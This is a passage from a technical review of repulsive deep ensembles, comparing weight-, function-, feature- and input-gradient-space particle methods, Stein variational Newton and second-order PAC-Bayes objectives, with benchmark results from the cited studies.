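$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left[\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right]$$

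Each member follows its own gradient, as in independent training, and the fraction adds the repulsion. The method is called Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) because it approximates steepest descent on the KL divergence when steps are measured in Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move and how far. D'Angelo and Fortuin call the resulting ensembles repulsive deep ensembles.

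In the example on the line, WGD moves the particles to 0.406 and 0.944. The gap between them grows to 0.54, a little less than under SVGD.

### Does repulsion make an ensemble Bayesian?

D'Angelo and Fortuin argue that WGD turns an ensemble into proper Bayesian inference. As the number of members goes to infinity, the kernel density estimate becomes exact. The update then follows the steepest descent of the KL divergence, and the members become samples from the posterior. Independent training doesn't guarantee this, no matter how many members the ensemble has.

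A real ensemble has perhaps five or ten members. Even on small problems, having many members is not enough for the argument to hold. With the fixed kernel from the example, infinitely many WGD particles would settle at a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, because the density estimate adds the kernel's own variance of 0.5 to that of the particles. The bandwidth also has to shrink as members are added, and under the median heuristic it shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. On a two-dimensional Gaussian, D'Angelo and Fortuin reported an almost perfect fit for SVGD and for two WGD variants with more elaborate estimates of ∇log q, but not for the plain kernel density version.

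They also fitted small networks to a one-dimensional regression problem whose training points lay in two clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treated as the gold standard, gave wide uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Independent ensembles missed this uncertainty, as did SVGD and WGD with repulsion between weights. Versions that repel the members' outputs came much closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result.

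In more dimensions, SVGD tends to bunch its particles together, a failure known as variance collapse:

- *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) traces it to a repulsive force that weakens as the dimension grows.
- *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) describes runs of 6,000 steps with 50, 100 and 200 particles on a standard Gaussian. With few particles in high dimensions, they shrank almost to a point.
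- *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) also finds that SVGD severely underestimates the variance, and calls 200 particles a relatively small number for 50 dimensions.
- Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *Characterizing Particle Inference Algorithms*, note that the variance estimated by SVGD falls in inverse proportion to the dimension.

*Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (Ba et al., 2022) linked the collapse to a bias in the driving term, and removing that bias made the variance estimates more accurate. WGD also changes the driving term but still depends on the density estimate.

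Collapse can also happen in one dimension if the target has several peaks. *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021), also by D'Angelo and Fortuin, reports that on a mixture of five Gaussians every particle ended in the peak nearest its start, whatever the bandwidth. Liu and Wang's 100 particles, however, found both Gaussians in a mixture of two despite starting far away. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) proposes letting each particle represent a whole distribution instead of a point, so that fewer are needed. A single such particle recovered a multivariate Gaussian exactly.

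### Density estimates with a million weights

A short calculation suggests that the density estimate is very poor at the size of a real network. Suppose ten points are drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Each has a length of about √d, and any two are about √(2d) apart. The correct push on a point w, which keeps the distribution unchanged, equals w and so has length about √d. Under the median heuristic, every kernel value between different points is about 1/10, and the WGD formula gives a push of length about 1.15/√d. This is too small by a factor of about 0.87d, so with a million weights the prior pulls each member inwards about 870,000 times as strongly as the other members push it outwards.

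The posterior of a large network stays close to the prior, which is usually Gaussian, along the many directions in weight space that the training data barely constrain, although the full posterior is not a standard normal distribution. Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, cite the same weakness of kernel density estimates as a reason to compute the repulsion in a small subspace.

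One could multiply the repulsive term by a constant to make up the difference. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, notes that the Bayesian derivation fixes this constant at 1, but that in practice people tune it to control training and the degree of diversity. Tuning it may well improve the predictions, but it gives up the guarantee that justified the term.

### Which prior, and why it matters

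Even a perfect sample from the posterior is limited by the quality of the prior. The usual prior is a Gaussian on every weight, which is convenient but isn't based on careful thought about which functions are likely. Yashima and colleagues cite evidence that such priors favour functions with spikes.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that independent ensembles are already Bayesian, under a prior learned from the data. If every member fits the training data equally well, Bayes' rule does not change a prior that splits all its probability equally among the members, so averaging them with equal weights is exact Bayesian averaging. They also prove that this prior is optimal by a standard criterion, the probability it gives the training data, provided that every member reaches the highest possible likelihood.

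The argument proves less about ensembles than its title suggests. Five identical copies of one best-fitting network meet the same conditions, so an ensemble can be Bayesian in this sense without being diverse. D'Angelo and Fortuin use a stricter sense, which requires a prior chosen before seeing the data, and independent ensembles don't meet that standard. Calling an ensemble Bayesian therefore doesn't establish that it will predict better.

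Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, minimise the average loss over a distribution of networks plus a penalty for differing from a reference distribution. A KL penalty of strength 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and no penalty gives independent training. A penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (a kernel-based distance between distributions) gives a new repulsive ensemble. Its repulsion comes from the penalty, whereas in WGD it comes from estimating a density. Their convergence proof also needs infinitely many particles and unlimited training time.

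The Bayesian interpretation is best supported on small problems. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies repulsion to networks that solve simple differential equations. The ensembles' uncertainties agreed well with reference answers from Monte Carlo sampling, which is practical on such problems. The method worked best when repulsion acted on the networks' outputs and the equations' unknown parameters, a much smaller space than that of the weights.

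### Why distance between weights adds little

Weight repulsion assumes that networks with distant weights behave differently. Reordering hidden units, as described earlier, breaks this assumption, and so does rescaling weights. For example, a ReLU unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2 computes 2·max(0, x), as does one with weights of 10 and 0.2. The two settings are about 9 apart, but an ensemble of both gains nothing. Members can therefore satisfy the repulsive term by rescaling their weights, without making different predictions.

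Independent members are also already far apart. Fort and colleagues found that their weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. If ten members have orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, the combined repulsion on one member from the other nine points almost entirely along its own weights, with a cosine of 0.95. The repulsion therefore mostly lengthens each weight vector, which works like slightly weaker weight decay. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, lengthening the weights of most layers doesn't change the function.

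This calculation is for an idealised case, but it fits the clearest experimental result. Yashima and colleagues trained ensembles of ten Wide ResNet-16-4 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, with five random seeds. A single network reached 77.4% accuracy, while ten independent networks and ten networks trained with weight-space WGD both reached 82.3%. After temperature scaling, NLL was 0.632 without repulsion and 0.633 with it, and ECE was 0.020 without and 0.021 with. On CIFAR-10 both ensembles reached 96.4%. They conclude that weight repulsion adds no diversity beyond what the random starts already provide.

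D'Angelo and Fortuin had reported small gains for weight-space WGD a year earlier, with ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 85.55% | 0.277 | 0.049 |
| SVGD | 85.14% | 0.287 | 0.052 |
| WGD, kernel density estimate | 85.90% | 0.276 | 0.053 |
| WGD, Stein estimate | 85.79% | 0.275 | 0.051 |

WGD was up to 0.35 points more accurate than independent training, with almost the same NLL and slightly worse calibration. SVGD did worse than independent training on all three measures, as expected if averaging gradients between distant networks is harmful. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the four methods had accuracies between 91.12% and 91.31%.

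The two studies differ in how well they trained the baseline. An ensemble with about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has much more room for improvement than one with 96%. Yashima and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which they say generally beats Adam on these tasks. Most earlier work on particle methods used Adam. The comparison with the stronger baseline is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to add the repulsion term to a well-tuned ensemble.

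### Adding curvature

Flöge, Moeed and Fortuin (2024), in *Stein Variational Newton Neural Network Ensembles*, kept the SVGD framework but used curvature to choose the steps. Gradient steps are slow where the posterior is wide and flat. For a normal target with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the gradient of the log density at x = 10 is only −0.1. Newton's method divides this by the curvature, here 0.01, which gives a step of −10 and reaches the peak at once. Stein variational Newton (SVN) applies this method to all the particles together. At each step it solves a system of linear equations whose entries combine a kernel-weighted average of the members' curvature matrices with products of kernel gradients, which carry the repulsion.

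For n members with d weights each, the system has n × d equations. Even ten small networks of 10,000 weights each give 100,000 equations, and a simple implementation would store a kernel matrix of ten billion numbers. Flöge and colleagues therefore used approximations. One can ignore the curvature blocks that link different members and solve a separate system for each member. One can also keep only the diagonal of each curvature matrix, or treat it layer by layer. Their last-layer version applies the Newton step only to the final layer and uses plain SVGD for the rest.

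SVN had a lower NLL than independent training, weight-space WGD and SVGD on all but one of the regression datasets tested. Its NLL was also clearly lower on three of five small binary classification tasks. On a dataset of credit applications, for example, all four methods had 84% accuracy, but SVN had an NLL of 0.62 and the others 1.03 to 1.05. All four were still badly overconfident. A classifier that was right 84% of the time and always stated a confidence of 84% would have an NLL of 0.44. Temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference between SVN and the other methods.

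On FashionMNIST, with a small convolutional network, the last-layer version reached 91.8% accuracy and an NLL of 0.241, against 91.6% and 0.259 for independent training. The full version with diagonal curvature did worse than independent training, at 90.7% and 0.261. Weight-space WGD did poorly in several of these tests. On one classification task it had an accuracy of 82% and an NLL of 1.31, against 86% and about 0.4 for the other three methods.

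The baselines did not include independent networks trained with curvature information, so part of the gain may come from a better optimiser for each member and not from how the members interact. Flöge and colleagues tested only moderately sized networks and say that performance on larger ones is unclear.

### What the 2026 theory adds

Two papers from 2026 study SVGD with infinitely many particles, which lets them track the whole distribution as it moves towards the target. In *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) proved that if the distribution starts close enough to the target, the KL divergence falls at least as fast as time to the power −γ/(s − 1). Here γ measures the smoothness of the target and the starting distribution (roughly, how many derivatives they have), and s measures the smoothness of the kernel.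 Smoother kernels converge more slowly because they blur the fine detail that the flow still has to correct. The Gaussian kernel, used in almost all the work above, is infinitely smooth, and Chizat and colleagues found that it leads to very slow convergence. They recommend a kernel with a sharp peak at zero distance, the roughest kind that still gives stable updates.

Even with the recommended kernel, for which s = (d + 1)/2, guaranteed convergence slows as the dimension d grows. With γ = 6, reducing the guaranteed KL divergence to a hundredth of its value takes about 2.2 times the total running time in 3 dimensions and about 46 times in 11. The theorem also requires γ to exceed d/2, so for a network with a million weights the posterior would need about half a million derivatives. Networks built from max(0, x) units do not come close to meeting this condition, because their loss has kinks.

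Carrillo, Skrzeczkowski and Warnett (2026), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent Dynamics for Highly Concentrated Kernels*, asked what happens as the bandwidth goes to zero while the kernel grows taller, so that its total strength stays the same. They proved that over any fixed period the flow approaches one in which a particle at w moves with velocity

$$\rho(w)\,\big[\nabla\log p(w)-\nabla\log\rho(w)\big]$$

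where p is the target and ρ is the current density of particles. The bracket is the ideal direction that WGD tries to estimate. SVGD with a narrow kernel multiplies it by the local density, so particles in sparsely populated regions barely move.

Carrillo and colleagues also proved that the flow converges to the target exponentially fast for a modified kernel whose strength depends on the target. Whether the limiting flow converges to the target with the standard kernel is an open problem. The case where the number of particles grows while the kernel narrows, as happens with the median heuristic, is also open in general. The order of the two limits matters because if the number of particles stays fixed while a Gaussian kernel narrows, the members stop interacting and SVGD reduces to independent training.

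## Repulsion between predictions and between features

Repulsion between weights adds little because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) instead applied particle methods such as SVGD to the members' outputs. Later researchers compared members by their features, their sensitivity to each pixel, or the similarity structure of whole layers.

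### Moving outputs by changing weights

Wang and colleagues pointed out that a good sample of the weight posterior can still predict badly. For example, ten particles may be at ten different peaks of the posterior that all compute the same function. They represent the posterior well, but their average prediction is no better than a single network's.

The method compares functions on a batch of inputs, since comparing them at every possible input is impossible. Let f_i be the list of member i's logits for every image in the batch. With 128 images and 100 classes, the list has 12,800 numbers. The kernel measures how similar two lists are. WGD then computes a direction for each list by combining the member's own gradient with a push away from the other members' lists.

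Training can't change the logits directly, only the weights. The method therefore multiplies the direction by the transpose of the Jacobian J_i, a table of how much each logit changes when each weight changes. In the version by D'Angelo and Fortuin, the update is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\,J_i^{\top}\left[\nabla_{f_i}\log p(f_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{f_i}k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}\right]$$

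In code, function-space training uses the same back-propagation as independent training, but adds the repulsion to the gradient of the loss at the output layer before propagating it back.

The outputs follow the intended direction only approximately. For example, in a network with one weight, f(x) = wx, a batch with the inputs 1 and 2 gives the Jacobian (1, 2). If the repulsion would raise the first output by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1, a step of size 1 changes the weight by 1 × 0.1 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.1. This lowers the outputs by 0.1 and 0.2, so the first output moves the wrong way. A large network has enough weights to follow the direction more closely.

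The update also needs a prior on functions. The one implied by a Gaussian prior on the weights has no usable formula, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimated its gradient from samples. Yashima and colleagues instead put a simple prior directly on the logits.

### Why it underfits image classifiers

Nearly every photograph in a dataset such as CIFAR-100 has one correct label, so members can't disagree about a training image without some of them becoming less accurate or less confident. Suppose an image has two possible classes, and two members give the true class log-odds of 4 and 5, or probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993. The likelihood pushes each member's log-odds up with a strength of 1 minus its probability, which is 0.018 for the less confident member. With the median heuristic, the WGD repulsion pushes that member's log-odds down with a strength of 0.46, about 26 times as much. A real batch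 spreads the repulsion over many images, so it is much weaker on each one, but it still opposes the label.

Yashima and colleagues suggested that the lack of room for disagreement might explain the underfitting. The underfitting itself is clear in their CIFAR-100 test with ten Wide ResNet-16-4 networks, where function-space WGD reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for independent training and 77.4% for a single network. Repulsion between outputs therefore removed about two-thirds of the accuracy gained by ensembling. On CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller, from 96.4% to 96.1%.

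D'Angelo and Fortuin found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 85.55% to 84.89%. But on FashionMNIST, function-space WGD did slightly better than independent training, with 91.26% accuracy against 91.12% and an NLL of 0.125 against 0.129. Some FashionMNIST classes, such as shirts and T-shirts, are hard to tell apart, which may let the members differ more.

One way around the problem is to compare members on unlabelled inputs. Wang and colleagues added random points near the training data to each batch. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a less computationally intensive version that applies repulsion only to the final layers, using auxiliary or augmented images. Members also have more room to disagree in regression, because the data rarely determine the curve between training points. *Uncertainty in Physics and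 AI* lists uses of repulsive ensembles in particle physics and cosmology.

### Mixing weight and output kernels

SVGD has another difficulty in function space because it averages the members' gradients. The version by Wang and colleagues averages the gradients with respect to the logits, then backpropagates the average through the Jacobian of the member it is updating. D'Angelo and colleagues argued that this treats the outputs as the same linear function of the weights for every member.

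They tried two alternatives. The first passes each gradient through its own member's Jacobian before averaging. This gives correct weight gradients, but it averages them according to how similar the members' outputs are, and members with similar outputs may have unrelated weights. The second, a hybrid, uses a weight kernel to average the gradients and an output kernel for the repulsion. The convergence proofs for SVGD don't apply to the hybrid because it has two kernels.

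They tested these on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32 networks, without data augmentation:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 85.43% | 0.296 | 0.064 |
| SVGD, weight kernel | 85.34% | 0.299 | 0.065 |
| SVGD, output kernel, one Jacobian | 81.95% | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| SVGD, output kernel, each member's Jacobian | 85.23% | 0.307 | 0.071 |
| Hybrid | 85.23% | 0.300 | 0.064 |
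| SVGD, weight kernel, with noise | 86.72% | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| Hybrid, with noise | 86.86% | 0.270 | 0.201 |

The output-kernel and hybrid rows use kernels on logits. Using each member's own Jacobian recovered more than three points of accuracy, so much of the underfitting in this test came from SVGD's gradient averaging. This averaging can't explain the result of Yashima and colleagues, because WGD doesn't average gradients.

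The last two rows add random noise to every update, which makes the particles behave more like samples from the posterior. The hybrid with noise beat independent training by 1.4 points, but SVGD on weights with the same noise came within 0.14 points of the hybrid, so output repulsion contributed very little of the gain. Calibration error more than tripled. On FashionMNIST, the hybrid without noise was the best method, with 89.08% accuracy against 88.86% for independent training. Adding noise reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 87.52%.

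### Feature-space WGD

Yashima and colleagues moved the repulsion from the logits to the features. They drew on a theory that ensembles work because images can be recognised in several ways. For instance, a photograph of a male lion shows both a mane and a face. If one member relies on the mane and another on the face, both recognise this lion, and the ensemble can still recognise a lioness by her face. Repulsion between features could encourage members to rely on different features without forcing them to disagree about easy images.

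Each member has its own feature extractor, which is the whole network up to the final layer, and all members share the final layer, the classifier. Without a shared classifier, distances between members' features would mean little. Suppose one member stores the strength of the mane in feature 1 and of the face in feature 2, and another stores them the other way round. For the same lion, their features might be (4, 1) and (1, 4), a distance of 4.2, although both have detected the same things. When the classifier is shared, feature 1 has the same effect on the class scores in every member, so extractors can't simply swap features and keep their predictions.

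A training step of feature-space WGD goes as follows:

1. Each extractor computes features for the batch, and the shared classifier turns them into predictions.
2. For each member, the algorithm computes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its features.
3. It finds the few directions in feature space along which these gradients are largest, and projects every member's features onto them.
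4. It computes the WGD repulsion between the projected features and maps it back to the full feature space.
5. It adds the likelihood gradient, the gradient of a prior on the features, and the repulsion, and back-propagates the sum through that member's extractor. The classifier follows the members' average gradient.

The projection helps because kernel density estimates work poorly in many dimensions. A Wide ResNet-16-4 produces 256 features per image, so a batch of 128 images gives each member 32,768 numbers. Projecting them onto five directions leaves five numbers per member, few enough for ten members to give a rough density estimate.

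It also removes feature differences that don't affect predictions. If the classifier gives two features identical weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction, so the likelihood gradient has no component in that direction. An image that every member classifies confidently has a gradient close to zero, so the chosen directions depend mostly on images the members are unsure about.

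In practice the projection made little difference. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 82.9% with five directions and 82.7% with three directions, ten directions or no projection, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points.

### The prior on features

The prior keeps the features from growing without limit as the members push one another apart. Yashima and colleagues used the same independent prior for every feature of every image and compared three shapes. A uniform prior does not pull features towards zero. A normal prior pulls a feature x towards zero with strength x/σ², which keeps growing with x. A Cauchy prior pulls with strength 2x/(σ² + x²), which is greatest at x = σ and then fades, so a few features can become very large, as they often do in trained networks.

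| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 82.9% | 0.624 | 0.017 |
| Normal | 82.7% | 0.628 | 0.017 |
| Uniform | 82.1% | 0.634 | 0.020 |
| Independent training, for comparison | 82.3% | 0.632 | 0.020 |

With the uniform prior, the method was slightly worse than independent training, so repulsion alone did not produce the gain. The prior alone did not help much either. A single network trained with the Cauchy prior was 0.2 points more accurate than an ordinary one, but its NLL was worse (0.883 versus 0.835), as was its ECE (0.044 versus 0.030). Yashima and colleagues concluded that the gain comes from the interaction between members. Training ten networks with the shared classifier and the prior but no repulsion would be a stricter test, but their ablations do not include it.

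### Accuracy and calibration

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, later reran the main methods as baselines for their own. Both groups trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds. Yashima and colleagues used Wide ResNet-16-4, and Trinh and colleagues used ResNet-18:

| Repulsion between | Accuracy (Yashima) | NLL | ECE | Accuracy (Trinh) | NLL | ECE |
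|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent) | 82.3% | 0.632 | 0.020 | 81.8% | 0.70 | 0.041 |
| Outputs | 79.0% | 0.715 | 0.018 | 80.1% | 0.76 | 0.042 |
| Features | 82.9% | 0.624 | 0.017 | 82.1% | 0.75 | 0.072 |

In the rerun, feature repulsion raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between seeds and half the original gain of 0.6. The calibration results also conflict. Yashima and colleagues scored every method after temperature scaling, but Trinh and colleagues don't mention doing so, which may explain part of the difference. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, feature repulsion again gave higher accuracy in the rerun (72.0% against 71.6%) but a much worse ECE (0.100 against 0.035). Anyone using the probabilities from feature-space WGD should therefore plan to rescale them.

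On CIFAR-10, both groups found a gain of 0.1 points. On ImageNet, Yashima and colleagues trained one ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks with each method. Both ensembles reached 78.0% accuracy. With repulsion, NLL was slightly worse (0.859 against 0.853) and ECE was slightly better (0.015 against 0.019). Repulsion had a clearer benefit on corrupted ImageNet images.

Yashima and colleagues compared heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each member's prediction. On all three datasets, the heatmaps were less alike under feature-space WGD than under independent training. The difference was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images did not change. More varied features evidently do not guarantee better predictions on images like those in the training set.

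Feature repulsion also needs spare capacity. For ten Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.2 points at width 2, 0.6 at width 4 and 0.5 at width 8. A narrow network may need most of its features to distinguish 100 classes, which leaves little room for alternatives. Ensemble size seemed to matter too. As Yashima and colleagues increased the ensemble to 20 members, independent training levelled off while feature-space WGD continued to improve.

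### The comparison with DICE and ADP

Yashima and colleagues also compared their method with DICE and with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP penalises members whose probabilities for the classes other than the top one are too similar, which leaves them free to agree on the top class. The results are accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Four ResNet-32 networks | Three Wide ResNet-28-2 networks |
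|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| ADP | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| DICE | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| Feature-space WGD | 77.6% | 80.6% |

Yashima and colleagues ran new experiments only for the last row, following the training procedure in the *DICE* paper. They copied the other figures, including those for independent training, from that paper. Small differences in code or hardware could shift accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points, as much as feature-space WGD gained on ResNet-32. Yashima and colleagues suggest that DICE did better on ResNet-32 because the network has only 64 features for 100 classes.

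Given the tie on Wide ResNet-28-2, feature-space WGD is the more practical choice because it needs no discriminator or adversarial training. The table does not show which method is more accurate. A fair test would run all four methods in the same code and tune them with equal effort.

### Comparing sensitivity to the input

Trinh and colleagues looked for a quantity that can differ between ensemble members without changing their predictions on the training images. They chose the input gradient, which measures how much the log-probability of the true class changes when each pixel changes slightly.

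On a training image with two pixels, both equal to 1, a member that computes 2x₁ and another that computes 2x₂ both output 2, but they rely on different pixels. Their input gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are orthogonal. If something covers the second pixel, changing the image to (1, 0), the outputs become 2 and 0. In general, two functions with the same input gradient everywhere can differ only by a constant.

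The method is again WGD, with a kernel that compares the members' gradients on each training image and averages over the batch B:

$$k(i,j)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\kappa\big(s_i(x),s_j(x)\big),\qquad s_i(x)=\frac{\nabla_x\log p_i(y\mid x)}{\lVert\nabla_x\log p_i(y\mid x)\rVert}$$

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel. Dividing the gradient by its length is necessary because the gradient shrinks towards zero as a member becomes certain of the label. The comparison then depends only on the relative importance of the pixels.

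The kernel can also repel the members more strongly in some directions than in others. Repelling them equally in all directions gave the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 82.1% compared with 81.8% for independent training. Trinh and colleagues also tried stronger repulsion along the directions in which the training images vary most, which encourages members to rely on those directions. This reduced clean accuracy to 81.4% but made the ensemble more robust to corrupted images. A mixture of the two settings kept the clean accuracy of 82.1% and some of the added robustness.

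On clean CIFAR-100, repelling input gradients gained 0.3 points over independent training, the same as feature repulsion in the same test. It left NLL unchanged at 0.70 and barely affected ECE, whereas feature repulsion made both worse. Repelling input gradients also avoids the underfitting of function-space repulsion, but it needs extra passes through each network to compute the gradients.

An older method, local independent training, penalises the squared cosine between members' input gradients and has no Bayesian derivation. It reached 81.9% in the same comparison, so the particle framework improved little on this older method for clean images.

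### Comparing the similarity structure of layers

Sharing a classifier makes final-layer features comparable between members, but not the features of earlier layers. Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, compared members at many layers without sharing any layers. They used CKA, which does not depend on the order of the units.

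For each layer of each member, the method computes a Gram matrix, which contains the similarity between the layer's features for every pair of images in the batch. It then centres the matrix and scales it to length 1, so that each member becomes a point on a sphere at each layer. The centred kernel alignment (CKA) of two members at a layer is the cosine of the angle between their points.

The simplest objective, minimising the cosine of the angle φ between two members, hardly moves them when they are nearly identical. The slope of the cosine has size sin φ, which is only 0.10 at 0.1 radians. Smerkous and colleagues therefore used hyperspherical energy, the sum of 1/φˢ over pairs of members, which works like the repulsion between electrons on a sphere. With s = 2, the slope of the energy at 0.1 radians has size 2,000. In a test with points on an ordinary sphere, minimising the cosine drove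 them into two opposite clusters, while minimising the energy spread them evenly. For networks, the steep slope made extra smoothing terms necessary.

The energy term changed the features a great deal. Among five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average CKA fell from 0.955 with independent training to 0.479. Weight-space SVGD had made the members slightly more alike, at 0.972. The effect on predictions was much smaller:

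| Dataset | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, with energy term | ECE, independent | ECE, with energy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.34% | 96.23% | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.81% | 80.72% | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| TinyImageNet | 62.95% | 63.10% | 0.089 | 0.098 |

On CIFAR-100, the ensemble lost more than a point of accuracy. Its calibration improved, though temperature scaling might have improved the independent ensemble's calibration as much. The main benefit was in detecting unfamiliar images. Differences in features should help there because, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, members with low CKA may agree on the training data and still disagree on new kinds of input.

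Repelling every layer equally made training difficult. The first layers of different networks tend to learn similar, useful features, which strong repulsion can destroy. Too much repulsion in the last layer can ruin accuracy. Smerkous and colleagues generally weighted repulsion more heavily in later layers and chose the exact weights for each dataset and architecture.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) measures diversity among 32 final layers that share one network as 1 − CKA. With the shared network frozen, diversity was 0.015 both for ordinary final layers and when training forced their weights to be orthogonal. A covariance-based objective that acts on what the layers compute raised it to 0.52. When the shared network trained along with the final layers, the objective had much less effect, raising diversity to 0.113 from 0.024 for both ordinary and orthogonal layers.

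## Second-order PAC-Bayes bounds as training objectives

With a repulsive method, the user must choose what to push apart and how strongly. The derivation of a second-order PAC-Bayes bound determines both. The bound is an upper limit on an ensemble's loss on new data, and it falls when the members assign different probabilities to the true class, so minimising it rewards that kind of disagreement.

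### What a PAC-Bayes bound is

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the average loss, on new data, of models drawn from a learned weighting of candidate models. As in Bayesian inference, a prior gives every candidate a weight before training. Training then produces the learned weighting, which may depend on the data in any way.

The bound is the models' average training loss plus a penalty. The penalty increases with the KL divergence between the learned weighting and the prior, so it grows as training moves the weights further from where they began. It also depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the bound can fail for at most 5% of the training sets one could have drawn.

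Suppose someone fixes 1,000 classifiers in advance, gives them equal prior weights and tests them on 10,000 examples, and the best one gets 10% wrong. Putting all the weight on that classifier gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. Its true error is then at most 11.7% with 95% confidence, according to a standard form of the bound that *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) uses as a starting point. With a million classifiers and the same test error, the KL divergence would be 13.8 and the limit 12.1%.

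A PAC-Bayes bound can serve as a training objective because it holds for all learned weightings at once, so it remains valid for the weighting that minimizes it.

NLL has no maximum, so it needs a different form of the bound. Let π be the prior, ρ the learned weighting, n the number of training examples and 1 − ξ the confidence level. Let L(w) be the NLL on new data of a network with weights w, and L̂(w) its average NLL on the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

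$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[L(w)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[\hat L(w)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)+\ln\frac{1}{\xi}+\psi}{n}$$

The quantity ψ measures how much training loss and true loss can differ under the prior. It depends on the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute it for a neural network. But it is the same for every ρ, so one can still find the ρ that minimises the right-hand side.

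### Why the ordinary bound favours a single model

The ordinary bound limits the average loss of single models, not the loss of their averaged prediction. Masegosa (2019) showed in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that if M networks minimise this bound together, the objective splits into M separate objectives, one per network. One optimal solution is therefore M copies of the single best network. Training the networks independently minimises the same objective, and they differ only because each run ends in a different basin.

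The Bayesian posterior also minimises the ordinary bound, so it concentrates on the single best model as the data grow. This is ideal if that model matches the true data distribution, but otherwise a mixture may predict better.

Suppose that 55% of a group of identical-looking inputs belong to class A and 45% to class B. Only two models are available: model 1 always gives A a probability of 0.9, and model 2 always gives it 0.1. Their expected NLLs are 1.094 and 1.314. With enough data, the ordinary bound is lowest when model 1 has all the weight. But weighting the two models 56 to 44 gives A a probability of 0.55 and lowers the expected NLL to 0.688.

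### The second-order argument

Masegosa's alternative starts from the loss of the averaged prediction. Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, later extended the argument to squared error and to majority votes. It has four steps:

1. The NLL of the averaged prediction equals the members' average NLL minus the Jensen gap.
2. The Jensen gap is at least as large as a term based on the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class.
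3. With high probability, the average NLL minus this variance term is no higher on new data than on the training data, plus a penalty for complexity and confidence.
4. Training should therefore minimise the average training NLL, minus the variance term, plus the complexity term.

The second step uses the second derivative of −ln p, which is 1/p². This decreases as p grows, so if no model gives the true class a probability above p_max, the second derivative is at least 1/p_max² over the range of the models' probabilities. The average of −ln p over the models therefore exceeds −ln of the average p by at least the variance of p divided by 2p_max².

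Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label. The mean probability is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. With p_max = 0.9, the variance term is 0.04 / (2 × 0.9²) = 0.0247. Subtracting it from the members' average NLL gives an upper bound on the ensemble's NLL of 0.3993 − 0.0247 = 0.3746. The ensemble's actual NLL is 0.3567, because the true Jensen gap is 0.0426.

The third step writes the variance as the average of p² minus the average product of the probabilities from two members drawn at random. This lets one treat each pair of networks as a single model with its own loss and apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs.

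For an ensemble of M networks with equal weights, the objective is

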